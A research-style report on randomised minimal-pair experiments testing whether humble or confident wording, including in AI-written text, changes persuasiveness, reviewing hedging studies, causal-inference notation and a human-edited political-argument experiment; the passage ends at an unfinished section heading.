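# Does Humble or Confident Wording Make AI-Written Text More Persuasive? Randomised Minimal-Pair Experiments

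## What a minimal-pair text experiment is and what it measures

In a minimal-pair text experiment, researchers write two versions of a text that make the same argument and differ, as nearly as they can manage, in only one feature of their wording. Each reader sees one version, picked at random, and the researchers compare how the two groups respond. The name comes from linguistics, where a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound, such as "pat" and "bat". In this report, the feature is how humble or confident the text sounds. This has become more important in practice with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because a developer can change the tone of everything such a model writes with a line or two of instructions.

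Suppose 500 people read a confident argument: "The city should close Mill Street to cars. Shops will undoubtedly gain from the extra people on foot." Another 500 read a humble version: "I think the city should probably close Mill Street to cars. I'm no planner, but shops might gain from the extra people on foot." Everyone then rates their support for the closure from 0 to 100. The confident group averages 54 and the humble group 50.

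If the versions differ only in tone, and the gap is too large to be chance, then tone caused it, at least for this argument and these readers. But the humble version here is also six words longer, and "might gain" is a weaker claim than "will gain", so readers could be responding to the length or the weaker claim. Such unintended differences are called off-target changes, and much of the effort in these experiments goes into avoiding them or cancelling them out.

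### Confident words, confident models and correct answers

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024, since extended to October 2025) treats persuasion as an intentional attempt to move someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) adds that persuasion excludes coercion and works through symbols, usually language. Both versions of the street argument are attempts to persuade in this sense, and the experiment measures which one is more persuasive.

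A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "might" or "I'm not sure", and a confidence marker, such as "undoubtedly", strengthens it. Either could be more persuasive. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) point out in *Winning Arguments* that a hedge might signal a weak argument but also soften the tone and make the argument easier to accept.

Intellectual humility is broader than hedging. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, divide it into three parts: respect for other people's views, attention to counterpoints, and admission of one's own limits or uncertainty. A text can have one part without the others. "You are probably too foolish to see this" hedges but shows no respect, while "the closure will hurt delivery drivers, and it is still right" grants a counterpoint without hedging. An experiment on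 hedging and an experiment on humility may therefore produce different results, and both can be correct.

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, argues that researchers should define any textual feature by what is in the text, not by its effect on readers. If they define humble writing as writing that disarms people, they cannot then test whether it does. Researchers can still run a manipulation check, which tests whether readers perceive the intended difference between the versions.

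Studies of AI-written text also need to distinguish expressed confidence, internal confidence and accuracy. Expressed confidence is how sure the text sounds. Internal confidence is how strongly the model favours its answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, or from how often the model contradicts itself when they ask again. Accuracy is whether the answer is right. In an illustration from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, a reader who sees only the model's explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.95, and the answer is wrong.

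How confident a model sounds is only weakly related to its internal confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 openly available models rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with the models' internal probabilities. On classification tasks, the correlation across questions averaged only 0.135.

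The same hedge from a model stands for different degrees of confidence in different settings, so models don't simply have their own consistent way of using hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models by calculating the average internal confidence behind each hedge. For GPT-5, averages from one set of questions missed the model's confidence by 0.11 on similar questions and by 0.26 on other kinds of question, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 on a measure of how well wording matches internal confidence, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated and 1 is a perfect match.

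An experimenter can therefore choose the tone almost freely. But if confident wording persuades more, the result shows only an effect of wording. Whether the persuaded readers end up nearer the truth depends on accuracy, which the experimenter has to measure separately.

### Why naturally humble and naturally confident texts make a poor comparison

Comparing humble and confident texts that people have already written would take less work than rewriting texts, but it would not isolate the effect of tone, because writers who differ in tone differ in other ways as well. Tierney and colleagues print two real survey answers on gun control. In the confident answer, the writer calls guns "weapons of murder" and wants legislation immediately. In the humble one, the writer calls the subject controversial and suggests that some basic legislation could be a start. If readers prefer one answer, the cause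 could be the humility, the vivid language or the size of the demand.

Tan and colleagues had the same problem on a much larger scale. They studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. They assembled 3,456 pairs, each matching a successful reply with an unsuccessful reply to the same post that used similar vocabulary. The successful replies contained more hedges, but also more words and more links. In a new set of pairs, the longer opening reply was the successful one about 60% of the time.

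When the researchers cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, the difference in links remained, but the difference in hedges was no longer significant. They warn that truncation removes real content, so this does not prove that hedges have no effect, and they make no causal claims. Still, the raw hedge count, which appears to favour humble wording, fits just as well with the explanation that longer replies win more often and contain more of most kinds of word.

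Features of machine-written text also vary together. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that model-written messages were longer and more complex than human ones and also projected more certainty. Asking a model for a different tone does not by itself solve this problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* notes that prompts for different persuasive styles produce texts of very different lengths.

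Randomly assigning readers to texts removes one source of error. On a forum, people choose what to read, and the readers of humble posts may be more open-minded to begin with. With random assignment, the two groups have on average the same ages, politics and prior opinions. However, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025) explain in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* that random assignment eliminates confounding from outside the text, but features inside the text remain correlated with one another. Recruiting more readers doesn't fix this, because even a million people reading the two gun-control answers would only give a very precise estimate of the combined effect of all the differences between them.

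### The document effect and the feature effect

Notation from Tierney and colleagues' experiment on humble political arguments makes the problem exact. Let T be the text's tone, with T = 1 for a humble text and T = 0 for a confident one. Let Z be all the other content that could affect a reader, such as vividness, evidence and length. Let Y be the reader's response, and let Y(T, Z) be the response a reader would give to a text with tone T and other content Z. Humble texts tend to have one kind of other content, Z₁, and confident texts another, Z₀. E stands for an average.

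The document effect is the effect of reading texts that have the feature, with everything that tends to come along:

Document effect = E[Y(1, Z₁) − Y(0, Z₀)]

The feature effect changes the tone and holds the content fixed:

Feature effect = E[Y(1, Z₀) − Y(0, Z₀)]

To connect them, imagine a text that perhaps nobody has written, with humble wording and the content of a confident text. The response to it is Y(1, Z₀). Subtracting this quantity from the document effect and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the effect in two:

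E[Y(1, Z₁) − Y(0, Z₀)] = E[Y(1, Z₁) − Y(1, Z₀)] + E[Y(1, Z₀) − Y(0, Z₀)]

The last term is the feature effect. The term before it is the part that runs through Z, where the tone stays humble while the content changes from what confident writers include to what humble writers include.

Return to Mill Street, and suppose that humble writers tend to cite sales figures from a similar scheme elsewhere while confident writers tend not to bother. With invented numbers, average support after reading might be:

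| | No sales figures (Z₀) | Sales figures (Z₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording (T = 0) | 54 | 57 |
| Humble wording (T = 1) | 50 | 56 |

When texts are compared as people naturally write them, the humble text scores 56 and the confident one 54, a document effect of +2 in favour of humility. But the humble text also contains figures (Z), and the confident one doesn't. Without figures, the humble text scores 50, so the feature effect of humble wording is 50 − 54 = −4. The figures add 56 − 50 = +6, and −4 + 6 = +2. A writer who saw only the document effect and added "I'm no planner" to a text without figures would lower its score by four points.

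In the table, humble wording lowers the score by four points in texts without sales figures but by only one point (56 against 57) in texts with them, perhaps because evidence reassures readers whom the hedges have made doubtful. A feature effect is therefore always an average over some range of content, and it can change when that range does. If half the texts have figures and half do not, the feature effect on Mill Street is −2.5. Lin and colleagues define what they call the isolated effect relative to a chosen distribution of the rest of the text.

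One reason to distrust a result from a single pair of texts is that the same kind of change can have different effects in different studies. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message variations, such as narrative against non-narrative format. The average effects were small, with a typical correlation of about 0.10. The 95% prediction intervals, which show where the effect in a new study is likely to fall, included both positive and negative values. To draw conclusions about humility in general, an experimenter needs many base texts (the texts from which the versions are made).

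It is also not always clear whether a feature belongs to T or Z, and length is especially hard to classify. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate, which is a reason to hold length fixed. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), however, argues that in its own texts, explanations that appeal to a social norm are longer because they contain the appeal, so adjusting for length would remove part of what is being tested.

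Both positions seem right for their own cases. The humility in "I'm no planner, but" consists of those words, so removing them removes it. A paragraph answering an objection belongs to T if the feature being studied is intellectual humility, which includes attention to counterpoints, and to Z if the feature is hedging. The researcher has to decide this before writing the texts. Separating T from Z also assumes that readers take the same words to mean the same thing, which is a less safe assumption for tone than for, say, topic.

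Tierney and colleagues point out that the two effects are useful to different people. A platform that ranks posts in a feed needs the document effect. If humble posts keep users reading, the ranking doesn't depend on whether the humility or the sales figures are responsible. There is also a scientific case for the document effect, which *Text-Transport* (2023), an earlier paper by Lin and colleagues, calls the natural effect. The paper gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism without that emotion may be hard to interpret.

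A writer deciding how to phrase an argument needs the feature effect, because the writer controls tone and content separately. So does someone evaluating whether a language model's confident tone is what persuades people. If the real cause is the amount of evidence the model supplies, telling it to sound less certain will leave most of its persuasive power in place. An evaluator can separate these two causes with the feature effect but not with the document effect. However, nobody can estimate the feature effect by comparing texts with identical words and different tones, because no such texts exist (statisticians call this a failure of overlap). The most direct way around this problem is to edit one text into two versions.

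### Ratings, attitudes and actions

Y can be any response, and experiments on tone have used different ones. Perceived persuasiveness is a reader's rating of how persuasive a text is. Attitude change is a change in the reader's own view, which researchers measure against an earlier answer or a control group. Behaviour is what the reader does afterwards, such as signing a petition or giving money. Noels and colleagues classify ratings as a proxy, since a reader can find a message persuasive in principle without changing their opinion.

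The control group is needed to tell whether either version persuaded anyone. On Mill Street, the confident version left readers more favourable than the humble one, with a score of 54 against 50. But if people who read nothing about the street averaged 60, both versions made readers less favourable.

Researchers disagree about whether persuasiveness ratings can stand in for attitude change. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a study of targeted advertisements, describes both sides. Several studies have found that people who rate a message as more persuasive also tend to change their attitudes more. Critics reply that a correlation across readers need not hold across messages. Easy-going readers might rate both versions of an argument highly and change their attitudes after reading either, while stubborn readers do neither. Ratings would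 then predict which readers change their attitudes but not which version changes them more, which is what a minimal-pair experiment is meant to find out. The study also cites a longitudinal experiment in which vaping-prevention advertisements that participants perceived as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. This supports the use of ratings, but two versions of one argument that differ by a few hedges are probably a harder test than a set of different advertisements.

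Effects on attitudes also don't reliably predict effects on behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with UK adults about real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 participants. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the earlier experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Telling the model to rely on information about the issue nearly tripled the effect on support for the petition, from 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations, but barely changed signing.

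Older evidence points the other way. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares effect sizes within 317 studies of 22 message variations, and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The conflict may be partly statistical, because a correlation from 15 points is imprecise (the 95% interval here is roughly −0.5 to 0.5) and the strategies in the later petition experiment differed little in their effect on signing, leaving less variation to correlate with other outcomes. It may also be partly real, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes moved mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did.

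*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's advantage over a professional canvassing firm extended to real donations to charity. However, the researchers had told the model to use a kind of information that had changed behaviour in earlier work. The result is good evidence that AI can outperform expert humans at changing behaviour as well as attitudes, but much weaker evidence that the wording that changes attitudes most will also change behaviour most. If a minimal-pair experiment measures only attitudes, any conclusion about what readers will do depends on that assumption.

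## Hand-written hedges and which kinds reduce persuasion

Long before language models could rewrite text, psychologists edited messages by hand to make speakers sound more or less confident. Hedges reduced persuasion in some of these experiments and made no difference in others. The results probably differed partly because researchers treated very different wordings as equivalent.

### Hedges mixed with hesitations and tag questions

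The research grew out of courtroom transcripts. In 1982 the anthropologist William O'Barr called the speech habits of low-status people in court "powerless language". These habits included hesitations ("um", "you know"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and hedges ("I guess"). They also included intensifiers ("very, very dark"), so adding emphasis may not make a text sound confident.

Sparks and Areni (2008), in *Style Versus Substance*, tested hedges together with other markers of tentative speech. They gave 118 American business students a printed testimonial for an invented computer scanner, the Scann-X. In one version the speaker talked plainly, and in the other the researchers added 48 markers to a text of just under 600 words: 18 verbal hesitations, 12 sounds such as "um", 12 hedges and 6 tag questions. Half the students read strong arguments (a scan takes 5 to 10 seconds, and the warranty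 lasts five years) and half read weak ones (a scan takes 5 to 10 minutes, and the warranty lasts 30 days). Half had five minutes to read and half had 20 seconds.

On a 7-point scale, students who read the plain version rated the scanner 4.50 on average, and those who read the powerless version rated it 3.74. Reading time did not significantly change this gap.

The students also listed their thoughts. Among those with five minutes to read, the plain version prompted an average of 3.5 thoughts about the arguments and 0.7 about the speaker. With the markers added, the averages were 1.4 and 2.9. This shift in attention meant that the weak arguments drew far less criticism in the powerless version, but the average rating of the scanner was still lower (3.04 against 3.70).

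This experiment can't show how much of the negative effect came from the hedges, because they made up a quarter of the markers and never appeared without the others. Twelve written-out "ums" alone might make a speaker look nervous or unprepared. The text also had about one marker for every twelve words, far more than most people would put in a written argument.

Experiments that test hedges separately from markers such as tag questions, so that their effects aren't confused, give mixed results. *How Hedges Impact Persuasion* (Oba and Berger, 2022) reviews several of them. Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) compared a message containing six different hedges with one containing none, and the hedged message was less persuasive. In *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message Processing, and Persuasion*, Hosman and Siltanen (2011) varied both. The tag questions changed what people thought of the speaker and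 the message, which indirectly affected their attitudes. The hedges had no effect, according to Oba and Berger.

The medium may also matter. Sparks and Areni report that in a 1998 experiment with a colleague, powerless language affected persuasion when people heard or watched the speaker but not when they read a transcript. In later experiments, including the one with the scanner, they did find an effect in print. Results from recorded speech may therefore not apply to written text.

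### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people take a speaker's confidence as a sign of how much the speaker knows, may explain why "I guess" would lower people's opinion of a scanner. The psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone tested this heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In each of three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise.

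One advisor was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the stocks such an advisor gives a 70% chance of rising do rise. The other gave more extreme estimates than the results justified. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and in two of the experiments the advisors' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed. Wake Forest University (2001), announcing the research, described a set of 24 stocks and reported that two thirds of the students would rather hire the more confident advisor.

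These advisors expressed their confidence as probabilities, and the students were choosing whom to trust, not whether to accept an argument. The experiments support the idea that people reward confidence, but they don't show that deleting "perhaps" from an essay will change a reader's mind about its subject.

The heuristic also has limits. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisors can even seem more expert with lower average confidence if their confidence varies more between predictions. That seems reasonable, since someone who is sure about one match and doubtful about another appears to know the difference between them. The research concerned forecasts, but it suggests that hedging every sentence of a written argument equally could do more harm than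 hedging only the doubtful ones.

### "Might", "probably" and "it seems to me"

Oba and Berger attribute the conflicting results to two differences among hedges. One is the likelihood they suggest, since "probably" makes a claim sound more likely to be true than "possibly" does. The other is perspective. "It seems to me" uses a first-person pronoun to tie the claim to the speaker, while "it seems" does not. Oba and Berger predicted that the personal version would be more persuasive because people who attach themselves to a claim appear to stand behind it, although one might expect it to be weaker because it reduces a general claim to one person's opinion.

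They began with 26 hedged versions of the sentence "This will be a great grill". Fifteen people rated, on 7-point scales, how good each version made the grill seem and how likely they would be to buy it. Hedges that suggested a higher likelihood scored better, and personal hedges averaged 4.86 against 4.53 for general ones. But every participant saw all 26 versions, so the differences in wording were hard to miss and participants could easily have guessed what the researchers were studying.

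The remaining experiments randomly assigned each participant to one wording. The first two measured a real choice between two articles, where picking the recommended one meant spending longer on the study for the same pay. The others averaged the same two ratings used in the grill study.

| Participants and setting | First wording | Second wording | Result (first against second) |
|---|---|---|---|
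| 111, choosing an article | "I believe this will be a great article" | "I guess this will be a great article" | 63% against 20% chose it |
| 111, choosing an article | "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | "Looks like this will be a great article" | 63% against 44% chose it |
| 400, buying a household product: likelihood | "Arguably" or "I'd argue" | "It feels like" or "It feels to me like" | 4.91 against 4.25 |
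| The same 400: perspective | "I'd argue" or "It feels to me like" | "Arguably" or "It feels like" | 4.86 against 4.38 |
| 527, buying a used car: trusted mechanic | "Almost certainly" | "It feels like" | 4.88 against 4.53 |
| The same experiment: someone who knows little about cars | "Almost certainly" | "It feels like" | 3.64 against 3.68 |
| 456, ordering a meal: experienced server | "I feel like" | "It feels like" | 5.37 against 4.53 |
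| The same experiment: new server | "I feel like" | "It feels like" | 4.30 against 3.97 |

The experiment with 400 people is the best test of both dimensions, because Oba and Berger registered their plan in advance and varied likelihood and perspective independently. The differences were about 0.6 standard deviations for likelihood and 0.4 for perspective. These are large effects for a change of wording, since the typical correlation of 0.10 that O'Keefe and Hoeken found across message variations corresponds to about 0.2 standard deviations. The effects were probably large because participants had little other information. The whole message was one sentence of praise from a stranger, and the hedge made up much of it. The same few words would probably matter much less in a 300-word argument with many reasons.

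The article experiments also included an unhedged recommendation, "This will be a great article". In the first, 63% of people followed it, the same as for "I believe". In the second, 68% followed it, against 63% for "Looks to me like". The groups were too small to support Oba and Berger's conclusion that these better kinds of hedge do no harm. With about 37 people in each, the 95% interval around a difference of zero runs from roughly −22 to +22 percentage points, so a substantial loss could have gone unnoticed. The gap between "I guess" and the other wordings is too large to dismiss because of group size, but the gap between "Looks to me like" and "Looks like" is less certain (p = 0.10).

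### Does perceived confidence explain the difference?

Oba and Berger argue that both dimensions affect persuasion by changing how confident the speaker seems. In the household-product experiment, participants also rated the speaker's confidence. Wordings that suggested a higher likelihood raised this rating by 1.40 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.50 points more persuasion. Multiplying these gives 0.70, about the size of likelihood's whole effect on persuasion. Perspective changed the confidence rating by 0.88 points, so the same calculation gives 0.44. Neither dimension had a detectable effect on persuasion once the analysis controlled for perceived confidence.

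The 0.50 is the weak point because Oba and Berger randomised the wording but not how confident each participant found the speaker. A participant in a generous mood might rate both the blender and the person recommending it highly, which would make perceived confidence look more influential than it is. The experiment therefore shows that these wordings change both perceived confidence and persuasion, but it is less certain that the change in perceived confidence causes the change in persuasion.

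The car and restaurant experiments were also meant to test whether confidence is what persuades. If it is, it should matter more when the speaker knows the subject. The results fit this. "Almost certainly" helped the trusted mechanic but not the person who knew little about cars, though the evidence for a difference between the two is borderline (p = 0.05). Personal wording helped the experienced server more than the new one. In the car experiment, the speaker also mattered much more than the hedge. The mechanic scored about a full point higher than the other speaker, while the choice of hedge changed the mechanic's score by only a third of a point.

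The published version of the research, *Effectively Communicating Uncertainty*, adds Reihane Boghrati as an author and a machine-learning analysis of millions of online reviews. The reviews show the same pattern as the invented blenders, but they have the same weakness as the ChangeMyView replies, since reviewers who hedge differently may also write differently in other ways. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator*, an article from Berger's business school, reports seven studies with results in the same direction. It also reports that personal hedges had a smaller effect when the speaker was a brand. *Effectively Communicating Uncertainty* finds that brands can still benefit from hedging when they speak through humanlike agents. The effect of a chatbot writing "I think" may therefore depend on whether readers see it as a speaker or as a company's product.

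### When an expert sounds unsure

In *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala (2010) found that experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty, while sources with little expertise were more persuasive when they expressed certainty. In three experiments, they showed consumers persuasive messages, such as a favourable restaurant review, and varied both the source's expertise and how certain the source sounded.

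They attribute this to surprise. Readers expect a professional food critic to sound sure and an amateur to sound tentative. When the critic expresses doubts, or the amateur expresses none, the mismatch catches readers' attention and they think harder about the message. This makes the message more persuasive if its reasons are good. By the same logic, surprise should make a message with poor reasons less persuasive, because attentive readers are more likely to notice the weaknesses.

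This conflicts with the car experiment, in which the expert was more persuasive when sounding surer. The messages themselves may partly explain the conflict. A restaurant review gives reasons that a surprised reader can examine, while "It feels like this car is in good shape" gives none, so the reader can judge it only by the speaker and the tone.

Surprise can't be the whole explanation, however. *Excellent Product … But Too Early to Say* (Ifie, 2020) found that tentativeness in product reviews lowered readers' intention to buy, but less so when the reviewer was a novice. If surprise were the main influence, tentativeness should have hurt novices more, because readers expect novices to be unsure. The kind of doubt may matter. A reviewer who hasn't owned a product for long lacks evidence, while a critic who is still unsure after eating the meal does not. An expert's hedge can therefore help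 or hurt, and researchers don't yet have a reliable rule for predicting which.

### Splitting humility into separate wordings

"Make it humbler" is too vague an instruction for an experiment. The humble argument for closing Mill Street, for example, contains four devices. "I think" is a personal hedge, and "probably" suggests a fairly high likelihood. Oba and Berger's results imply that neither should reduce persuasion much. "Might" suggests a low likelihood and is the most likely to reduce persuasion. "I'm no planner" describes the source's expertise, which changed the effect of the other hedges in several of these experiments. If this version is less persuasive than the confident one, the researcher will not know which of the four to remove.

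All four admit limits or uncertainty, so the other two parts of intellectual humility need wordings of their own.

Experiments should name each wording and randomise it separately. For the sentence "Closing the street will help shops", one version could insert "probably", another could replace "will" with "might", and a third could open with "I'm no planner, but". A further pair could compare "It seems that closing the street will help shops" with "It seems to me that closing the street will help shops". The experiment also needs the unhedged sentence. Without it, a researcher can learn that one hedge is more persuasive than another, but not whether either is less persuasive than no hedge.

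The pair with "it seems" comes closest to a true minimal pair, because the two sentences differ by two words and make nearly the same claim. Hedges of likelihood are harder to isolate, since they change the claim along with the tone. Oba and Berger cite work on the language of CIA analysts, in which "almost certainly" means a probability of around 90% and "likely" means around 75%. A reader who is less persuaded by "might" than by "probably" may therefore be responding to the lower probability rather than the tone. Some of Oba and Berger's own pairs also vary the apparent basis for the claim, since "I'd argue" suggests reasons and "it feels to me like" suggests a hunch.

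The researcher must also decide who appears to be speaking. If the effect of a hedge can change direction between a food critic and an amateur, a result for unsigned text may not hold once readers learn that an expert, or an AI model, wrote it. Giving every reader the same description of the source makes the comparison fair, but the result then applies only to that source. To test whether the effect changes direction, the researcher must also randomise the source, so that each wording appears under both descriptions.

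## Political arguments edited by people to be more or less humble

Most of the experiments on hedging used a handful of short messages written by the researchers, so the results may depend on those particular messages. To get a more varied set, Tierney and colleagues asked ordinary people to write several hundred political arguments. They then asked other people to make the humble arguments less humble and the rest more humble, and had a third group rate all the versions. Raters found the humble versions much less aggressive and slightly less persuasive, but there are several reasons to doubt that humility alone caused the difference in persuasiveness.

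### Writers, editors and evaluators

The writers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Tierney and colleagues taught them the three parts of intellectual humility, then asked them to mark short statements as humble or not and highlight the words that showed it. Only writers who answered correctly could complete the survey.

One non-humble statement begins "There are obviously too many limits on gun purchases." One humble statement begins with the concession that gun control might stop regular Americans from buying a gun, followed by an argument that it has done good on balance. The statements were on a topic the writer would not be writing about, so that nobody could simply repeat them.

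Each writer then wrote at least four sentences giving an opinion on gun control, climate change or immigration. Tierney and colleagues told one group to show intellectual humility and the other group not to. The writers produced 176 humble arguments and 167 non-humble ones.

Editors received the same kind of training. Each made somebody else's humble argument less humble, or the reverse, while trying to keep everything else the same. For example, an argument about background checks had to stay on that topic. Editors could copy and paste the original to preserve even its typing errors. Each original had a little over four edited versions on average, so a writer's argument was still usable if one editor was careless. There were 1,830 texts in total, including the originals.

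Finally, 1,400 evaluators gave 6,994 evaluations, about five each. They used five-point scales to rate how aggressive, informative and well articulated an argument was, and how persuasive they found it themselves. They also rated how persuasive it would be to someone undecided on the issue, and how much they would enjoy a conversation with its author.

The evaluators learned what intellectual humility was only after they had given these ratings. They then rated a different set of texts for humility, from 0 to 100. This order was sensible because evaluators who knew the study was about humility might have adjusted their other ratings to suit what they thought the researchers wanted.

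The humility ratings served as the manipulation check. Tierney and colleagues dropped edits that had moved in the wrong direction (5.95%), such as a supposedly humbler version that scored as less humble than its original. They then dropped originals that had no edits left (4.74%). This left 1,682 texts and 6,195 evaluations. (The paper's breakdown by topic adds up to 6,571 evaluations before filtering, not 6,994, but the final figures add up correctly.)

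So most editors changed the humility in the direction they intended. But the check was lenient, since an edit that moved the rating by a single point out of 100 would pass. Evaluators also did not rate whether the rest of the argument had stayed the same, which is just as important.

### Why people wrote the texts

No language model wrote or edited any of these arguments. Tierney and colleagues considered Imai and Nakamura's 2024 proposal to have a model generate texts that differ only in the chosen feature. They rejected it because it depends on an assumption about how the model internally represents that feature and the rest of the text. Language models are too opaque for anyone to test this assumption.

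They also decided against picking matched texts from an existing collection, an approach Fong and Grimmer developed in 2023. That approach requires a suitable collection, and researchers must know in advance which other features to match. Asking people to write new arguments avoids both problems and gives a wide range of natural wording. Anyone can also check an edit by comparing it with the original.

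These are good reasons to use human writers, but weaker reasons to avoid machine editors. Anyone can audit a model's edits in the same way, and the untestable assumption comes from Imai and Nakamura's statistical method, not from machine editing in general. A researcher could have a language model do the editing and keep the rest of the design.

These results are limited as evidence about AI-written text because the writers were human. The question about enjoying a conversation referred to "the MTurker who wrote this opinion", so evaluators knew that the author was an ordinary person doing paid tasks. When such a person writes "I'm no expert", it is probably true. Karmarkar and Tormala found that sources with little expertise were more persuasive when they sounded certain, so humility may have been especially likely to make these arguments less persuasive. Readers might react differently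 to the same words from an AI model.

### Comparing each argument with its own edits

To estimate the effect of humility, Tierney and colleagues compare each original only with its own edits. For original text i, let Hᵢ be the average rating of its humble versions and Aᵢ the average rating of its non-humble versions. If the original is humble, Hᵢ is simply its own rating and Aᵢ is the average for its edits. If the original is not humble, it is the other way round. With N originals, the estimate is:

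Estimated feature effect = (1/N) × Σᵢ (Hᵢ − Aᵢ)

The symbol Σ means that the differences are added up over all the originals.

Suppose a non-humble argument for gun control scores 3.0 for persuasiveness and its two humble edits score 2.6 and 3.0. Then H is 2.8 and A is 3.0, so H − A is −0.2. If a humble argument about climate change scores 4.0 and its only edit, a non-humble one, scores 4.2, H − A is again −0.2. The average over the two originals is therefore −0.2.

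Pooling the five texts gives an average of 3.2 for the three humble texts and 3.6 for the two non-humble ones. This gap of −0.4 is twice as large as the gap between versions of the same original. The difference arises because readers rated every version of the gun-control argument lower, and that argument supplies two of the three humble texts but only one of the two non-humble ones. Comparing versions of the same original removes this distortion, along with the influence of anything else the editors left alone, such as evidence or vivid language, even if the researchers never thought of it.

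If every edit reverses the humility and changes nothing else, and if readers receive texts at random, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. Tierney and colleagues calculate it with a weighted regression that gives each original its own baseline and adjusts for some evaluators giving higher ratings than others. The weights prevent an argument with many edits from counting for more than an argument with one. In the gun-control example, each of the two edits would get half the weight of the original.

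Editing in both directions gives some extra protection against mistaking the effect of editing for an effect of humility. Suppose that any editing lowers a text's rating by 0.1. The effect of humility would then look 0.1 too low among the 167 non-humble originals, where the humble versions are the edited ones, and 0.1 too high among the 176 humble originals, where the non-humble versions are. Across all 343 originals, these errors almost cancel, leaving an error of less than 0.003.

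However, this does not protect against changes that accompany humility itself. If editors weaken claims whenever they add humility and strengthen them whenever they remove it, the humble versions will make weaker claims in both groups, and the errors will add up instead of cancelling.

### Less aggressive and slightly less persuasive

The table gives the effect of humble wording on each rating, in points on the five-point scale. The 95% intervals are the effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

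| Rating | Effect of humble wording | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −0.57 | 0.06 | −0.69 to −0.45 |
| Informative | −0.17 | 0.07 | −0.31 to −0.03 |
| Persuasive to the evaluator | −0.16 | 0.07 | −0.30 to −0.02 |
| Persuasive to someone undecided | −0.08 | 0.06 | −0.20 to 0.04 |
| Well articulated | −0.01 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.13 |
| Enjoyable to talk to the author | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.17 |

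The effect on aggressiveness is more than nine times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The effect on persuasiveness is much smaller, a drop of 0.16, or 4% of the scale's range. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is plausible for a five-point scale, the drop is about 0.13 standard deviations. That is well below the 0.4 and 0.6 that Oba and Berger found for one-sentence recommendations.

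The evidence for this smaller effect is also weak. Tierney and colleagues tested six outcomes, and they report that the effects on informativeness and on persuasiveness to the evaluator are significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level. Either result would be reasonable evidence if it were the only outcome tested, but with six independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be about 26%.

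The Bonferroni correction for multiple tests divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here six, which lowers it to 0.0083. The aggressiveness result easily meets this threshold, but the informativeness and persuasiveness results don't. The correction is somewhat too strict here because the six ratings are related. It would also be unnecessary if the researchers had named persuasiveness in advance as the main outcome, but they treat all six as main outcomes. A small negative effect on persuasiveness is still the best estimate from this experiment, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

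Tierney and colleagues also conclude too quickly that humility has no impact on how persuasive an argument would be to others. The interval runs from −0.20 to 0.04, so it includes a loss of persuasiveness as large as the one they found for the evaluators themselves. The two estimates differ by only 0.08, and the experiment gives little reason to think that humility affects one kind of persuasiveness and not the other.

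The researchers describe an apparent paradox, in which humble wording makes an argument less aggressive but also less effective. They compare this to negative political advertising, which works even though people dislike it. The comparison fits only loosely, because evaluators did not expect to enjoy talking to the humble authors noticeably more than to the others, even though humble wording made the arguments much less aggressive.

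Tierney and colleagues suggest that humble wording made the arguments less persuasive by undermining their authority, conviction and confidence. This is plausible, since Oba and Berger found that weaker hedges made speakers seem less confident. But Tierney and colleagues' experiment cannot test this explanation, because the evaluators did not rate how confident the writers seemed.

### Ratings from readers who may already agree

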